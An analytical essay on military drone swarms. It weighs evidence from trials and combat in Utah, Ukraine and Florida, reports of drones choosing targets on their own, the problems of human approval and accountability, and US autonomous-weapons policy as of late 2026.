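In a later experiment, reported in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to name its color and rate their workload. They tended to report a higher workload when the swarm had shrunk slightly since the previous clip than when its size had stayed the same, and they made more mistakes when it had grown by eight drones or more. Watching clips is much simpler than commanding a swarm, but swarms in the field also change size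 as drones land or drop out. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to set one manageable swarm size for all tasks.

### Seven drones in Utah

The Army's EDGE22 exercise, in Utah in April and May 2022, looks like a step backwards judged only by the number of drones. Atherton reported in Popular Science that it had four swarms of up to seven drones, with one operator per swarm. Soldiers launched them in four waves. The first scouted, and the second was meant to overwhelm the enemy's ability to detect and track drones. The third attacked or directed artillery, and the fourth assessed the damage.

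Accounts differ on whether the same person directed all four waves. The Army's release, *Interoperability key to successful EDGE22, future conflicts* (Tolson, 2022), mentions only one pilot on the ground for "the swarms' tasks". The War Zone's *28-Drone Swarm Just Led The Way For A Simulated Air Assault Mission* (2022) reports a single operator for all 28 drones. Seven drones per person is the safer ratio, because the waves launched in sequence and no account establishes that one person directed all 28 at the same moment.

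Atherton wrote that one person could now do work that would previously have taken seven pilots. The Army made a smaller claim, that the same operations would have required three or four people a year earlier. Atherton also described a third wave "with weapons", but the Army told The War Zone that every drone carried reconnaissance equipment, and the enemy positions they destroyed were simulated.

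At Fort Campbell, DARPA tested how far software and a good interface could raise the number of robots per operator. The 130 robots in the swarm were cheap, had short battery lives, stayed within one small training town and never had to share a target with a helicopter crew. At EDGE22, the Army tested whether ALTIUS 600 drones could find targets and pass the information to later waves, a helicopter and troops on the ground. Those drones weighed at least 20 pounds, could fly for four hours or more and had a range of 276 miles.

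The consequences of an order were different too. Sending a rover to the wrong door wastes a few minutes, but an operator who passes on the wrong coordinates could direct artillery at the wrong place. An operator may have more to check with seven drones that can each supply coordinates for artillery than with 130 that only read tags, especially if a person must approve each attack.

EDGE22 still had artificial conditions, and a spokesperson acknowledged that the team had to solve problems before it could "eventually" launch a wave of seven drones. The Army added realistic targets and simulated enemy radar emissions in a later user test of similar drones, according to its *US Army Yuma Proving Ground supports milestone user test of launched effects*.

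## Combat use and the decision to attack

On 1 March 2020, Turkey sent several armed drones against a Syrian military convoy and base, killing 19 people. Some media reports called the attack a swarm, but Atherton did not when he wrote about it in C4ISRNET three days later. Samuel Bendett's test for a swarm requires drones to be autonomous and to coordinate among themselves. The Turkish drones met neither requirement, because they had remote pilots and any coordination was presumably between people.

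The drones were also much more expensive than the cheap ones Atherton had imagined in the Perdix article. Syrian air defenses shot down at least seven, including at least one Anka-S, which costs tens of millions of dollars. Bendett thought Turkey could accept such losses because no pilot died, and noted that the attack also gave Turkey information about Syrian defenses.

Atherton concluded that a remotely piloted salvo is "just as deadly" for the people targeted. That is true of the explosion, but it still matters who or what chose the target. Jamming the radio link may prevent an attack if a pilot is aiming, but it may not stop one aimed by software. Investigators can also ask a pilot why a truck looked like a military target, while an attack aimed by software may leave them no pilot to question.

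### Whether a true swarm had fought

Maaike Verbruggen's *Drone swarms* (2021) repeated Bendett's remark the following February, crediting it only to "one expert". Verbruggen, an arms control researcher, was responding to commentators who had described drone attacks in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh as swarms, and wrote that the drones in such attacks had remote pilots or followed preset programs. No true swarm, according to Verbruggen, had yet been used in combat anywhere.

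Bendett was talking about one attack, so the remark alone can't support that wider claim. Verbruggen also looked at other supposed swarms, including a military display in India, where the drones did not interact. In the 2019 attacks by Yemeni rebels, one application probably sent commands to many drones that did not communicate with each other.

Verbruggen had three main worries about real drone swarms. An operator may not be able to keep track of so many drones. Messages between drones also share limited bandwidth with the operator's messages, and could crowd them out when the swarm is busy. And drones that adapt to each other and their surroundings may do things nobody planned, which could violate international law.

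The Fort Campbell experiment makes the first worry look less serious for scouting, since its operators were seldom overloaded, but they did not have to judge whether real people were lawful targets. On the third worry, Verbruggen described a US Air Force test in December 2020 that used only two weapons and a fixed playbook of behaviors. The weapons still bombed the wrong target, which shows that limiting what a swarm can do doesn't ensure that it acts in the right place.

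Later in 2021, Israeli officials told local media that their military had used a swarm to find and attack militants in Gaza. The military appears to have said nothing about swarming since, so the claim is hard to check.

### Three drones over a trench

The evidence from Ukraine is much better. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima as *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, describes attacks using software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. The account comes from the company and from a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times.

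A common mission uses one reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs. The operator gives them a zone to search and a command to engage. The reconnaissance drone maps a route to the enemy trench for the bombers, and the drones then decide among themselves which one drops its bombs and when. They can also adapt if a battery runs out.

The crew consists of three people, a planner, an operator and a navigator, instead of the nine the same mission would otherwise take. That is still one crew member for every drone. The officer said other units had used up to eight drones at once. These groups are much smaller than the 130 robots at Fort Campbell, but they faced an opponent trying to stop them.

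The three drones are a swarm by Bendett's 2020 test, because they have some autonomy and they coordinate. Atherton's statement that swarming autonomy was still a research project was reasonable in 2020 but is now out of date. Swarmer dates its first use in combat to April 2024.

By 2025, Bendett himself was applying a stricter standard. He told The Cipher Brief, in an article that discussed the Swarmer attacks, that the components of a swarm existed but that "none of it has really come together yet". He wanted to know whether the drones could adapt when a target moved or conditions on the ground changed. Bombing a fixed target such as a trench doesn't test this very well.

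It is also unclear how often Ukraine uses the software for swarming. In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025), Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, gave a total of more than 70,000 operations, and the company later put it above 100,000 missions. Neither figure shows how many of those missions involved drones coordinating with each other. The officer's figure of "more than a hundred" is far smaller but more useful, because it comes with a description of what the drones did.

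Verbruggen was right to worry about bandwidth. At one point the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network, even though the officer normally flew only three at a time.

### The armed American demonstration

On 8 January 2026, US troops launched four small drones, some carrying plastic explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks at Camp Blanding, Florida. According to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), a single operator commanded the group, and a lead drone guided the other three to their targets. The demonstration was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project to test ways of fighting with and against AI.

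A defense official said that the drones shared a communication system and struck almost simultaneously, but did not say whether they used AI. Simultaneous explosions are weak evidence of coordination, because people can also time drones to hit their targets together. It would be more informative to know what the other three would have done if the leader had crashed on the way.

Under the strict definition in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* (Bates and Quick, 2025), a group that depends on its leader is not a swarm. The paper argues that most of what companies sell as swarms is just a lot of robots maneuvering at once. Its example is a battle between two forces of 500 drones. In one force, a person directs scripted formations and each drone picks a nearby enemy. In the other, the drones decide together which of them will attack which target.

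If ten drones find ten tanks and each attacks the nearest one, four drones may hit the same tank. To avoid this, they have to share a list of which drone attacks which tank, and keep it consistent while messages go missing and drones get shot down. Making each drone better at recognizing tanks doesn't solve this coordination problem.

Bates runs a company that licenses such software, so she has a commercial reason to say that the Pentagon should ask for it, but her technical point is still good. It also raises the question of whether the two bombers in the Ukrainian missions could complete an attack if they lost the reconnaissance drone, which the Journal doesn't report. The Ukrainian drones do at least divide up an attack among themselves, while nothing published about Camp Blanding shows that the drones there did so.

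### Reports of machines killing on their own

In the Brookings essay on loitering munitions, Atherton discussed an attack on a convoy in Libya in March 2020, the same month as the Turkish strike in Syria. The Libyan attack may have been the first time a drone selected and attacked people by itself, but Atherton wrote that it was hard to say definitively whether a robot had made the decision to kill.

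In June 2026, New Scientist reported a similar claim, this time from a named source, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone manufacturer Aero Center. He said Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones in combat two years earlier (Oxford Internet Institute, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters were sent toward the front near Bakhmut to destroy whatever they encountered.

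The test may well have happened, but it is less certain that the autonomous drones killed anyone. According to InternetUA's account of the test (2026), piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the conclusion that the autonomous drones had killed them was based on that sighting. The soldiers could have died from other causes. These accounts also don't report that the ten quadcopters communicated with each other. If they didn't, they were ten separate autonomous weapons rather than a swarm.

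The evidence is stronger for a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, because investigators had the wreckage. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), summarizing the New York Times, says the drone was apparently heading for a petrol station when it hit a wall. Ukrainian investigators examined the remains of this drone and others and concluded that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Their conclusion needs some caution because they work for one side in the war. This report, too, concerns a single drone rather than a swarm.

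Credible reports describe drones that coordinate an attack under some human direction, and a drone that chose its own target while operating alone. None reliably describes a group of drones that coordinated an attack and chose its own targets.

### Who chooses, approves and answers

In a 2018 New York Times Magazine article, Atherton asked when militaries can and should let machines decide to take a human life. Atherton found no consensus among military planners, human rights organizations and ethicists, according to the passage that Gildea quotes. The question is harder with a swarm because several people and several machines each make part of the decision.

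Kupriienko said of the three drones over the trench, "You set the target and the drones do the rest." But in the officer's account, the operator sets a zone and the drones look for an enemy position inside it. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent if the zone contains only one trench, but if it also contains a farmhouse, the software has to select the target.

Swarmer says that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. The officer's account is consistent with two versions of this. The operator may look at a position after the drones spot it and then order the attack, or may give the order beforehand, to take effect when the drones find a matching target. In the second case, a human is in the loop for the mission, but nobody has approved an attack on that particular position.

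Keeping a human in the loop doesn't help much if that person simply accepts what the machine reports. Atherton gave two examples from the 2003 invasion of Iraq in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The Patriot air defense system misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and American troops shot it down, killing both crew. The system also misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a missile, and the pilot died after the operator approved the shot "without independent scrutiny" of the information.

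The numbers explain part of the problem. In the first 30 days of the war there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter, and 41,000 flights by aircraft. Suppose that the system mistook only one flight in a thousand for a missile. It would have raised 41 false alarms, so even if it caught all nine real attacks, 82 percent of its warnings would have been wrong. A drone swarm searching a town would face a similar problem, because most of what it sees there is not a target. (The coded tags at Fort Campbell spared the robots this difficulty.)

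Atherton also reported that Larry Lewis, who studied such errors for the Center for Naval Analyses, suggested that a drone could move closer and check before anyone fires, since machines can take risks that soldiers can't. This should suit swarms, because it is worth losing one cheap drone to avoid bombing a farmhouse. But checking takes time, and speed is one of the advantages militaries hope to gain.

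Approval of an attack is useful only while someone can withdraw it. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small, remotely piloted drones. If a drone lost its signal, software trained on images of bombers took over and steered it to one, according to Scientific American. Jamming therefore did not cancel the attack, and would have kept a pilot from calling the drone back. This is less worrying at a bomber base than in a town, because little else at the base looks like a bomber.

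An enemy with a jammer can easily defeat a drone that abandons its attack when its link fails. Atherton had noted this dilemma for loitering munitions, and better swarms may make it worse. The ideal swarm of Bates and Quick stays coordinated over short-range links while the enemy jams its communications with people, so it would keep fighting effectively when nobody could tell it to stop.

It can be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. If the reconnaissance drone labels a cellar as a trench and a bomber hits it, the bomber has worked correctly. The fault could lie with the recognition software, the operator who drew the zone too widely, or the commander who used the system in a place with civilians. Atherton cited the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who wants a more detailed classification of failures so that investigators can assign responsibility. This would help only if the drones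 recorded what each one detected and transmitted, and the drones may not survive the mission.

### Are swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in drone warfare, argued in an article for the Modern War Institute that armed swarms are weapons of mass destruction if they are fully autonomous, meaning that they move and choose targets by themselves.

The harm has no natural limit, because an attacker can keep adding drones. Kallenborn pointed to Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. He wrote that a group of that size could certainly cause mass casualties if each drone carried a bomb. He also argued that such swarms can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. A very large swarm may be impossible for people to control, which pushes militaries to let the software choose targets. The software would then have to recognize an injured soldier,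 or tell a rake from a rifle, when the view is poor.

If governments accepted that these swarms are weapons of mass destruction, the treaties that restrict such weapons on the seabed and in outer space would cover them. Kallenborn also wanted export controls and norms against using the swarms.

The Intel example is weaker than it looks because the drones were performing light shows. Verbruggen notes that those at the 2018 Winter Olympics flew programmed patterns without interacting. The shows demonstrate that one company can fly 2,018 drones at once, but not that the drones can find their own targets. Verbruggen's points about bandwidth and the limited power of small drones also suggest that a swarm gets harder to run as it grows.

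The casualties in Kallenborn's example come from the number of bombs, so 2,018 remotely piloted drones would also qualify. Three autonomous drones bombing a trench would fit his description of the weapon but cause less harm than an ordinary artillery barrage. Kallenborn partly concedes this when he says that a two-drone attack on a military base probably shouldn't justify foreign intervention, while 10,000 drones attacking civilians might.

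He also concedes that defenses could reduce the harm and that telling targets apart is easier at sea, where warships look different from civilian vessels. That makes it hard to call the weapon inherently indiscriminate, because how well it distinguishes targets depends on where it is used and on its software, which can improve. His argument about control is more persuasive. A person can't check thousands of targets one by one, so anyone who builds an armed swarm of that size has more or less decided in advance to let it choose its targets. A limit on how many attacks one person may approve at a time would address this more directly than the label would.

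### US policy

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The directive doesn't ban them. It requires testing, limits on where they operate and a way to terminate an attack, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

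Under the directive's definition, the drones are autonomous weapons if the operator orders the attack and the drones then select the trench, but not if the operator gives the order after seeing the trench. The Swarmer reports don't include this detail.

CSIS argues that the definition should explicitly cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because people still tend to apply it to the drone or missile itself. This would be useful for swarms, because when three drones jointly decide which of them will bomb, examining any one of them won't reveal how the group decided.

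On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It makes commanders accountable for protecting Americans' civil liberties and privacy, but doesn't specify who is responsible when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target.

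The update was due on 3 September. By early December, no reliable public source had reported that the Pentagon had issued it, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. Some of the new policy may stay secret anyway, since the order also provides for a classified annex.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programs together. A 30 November memo, described by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October for initial operations. Vincent lists no deadline for the revised directive.
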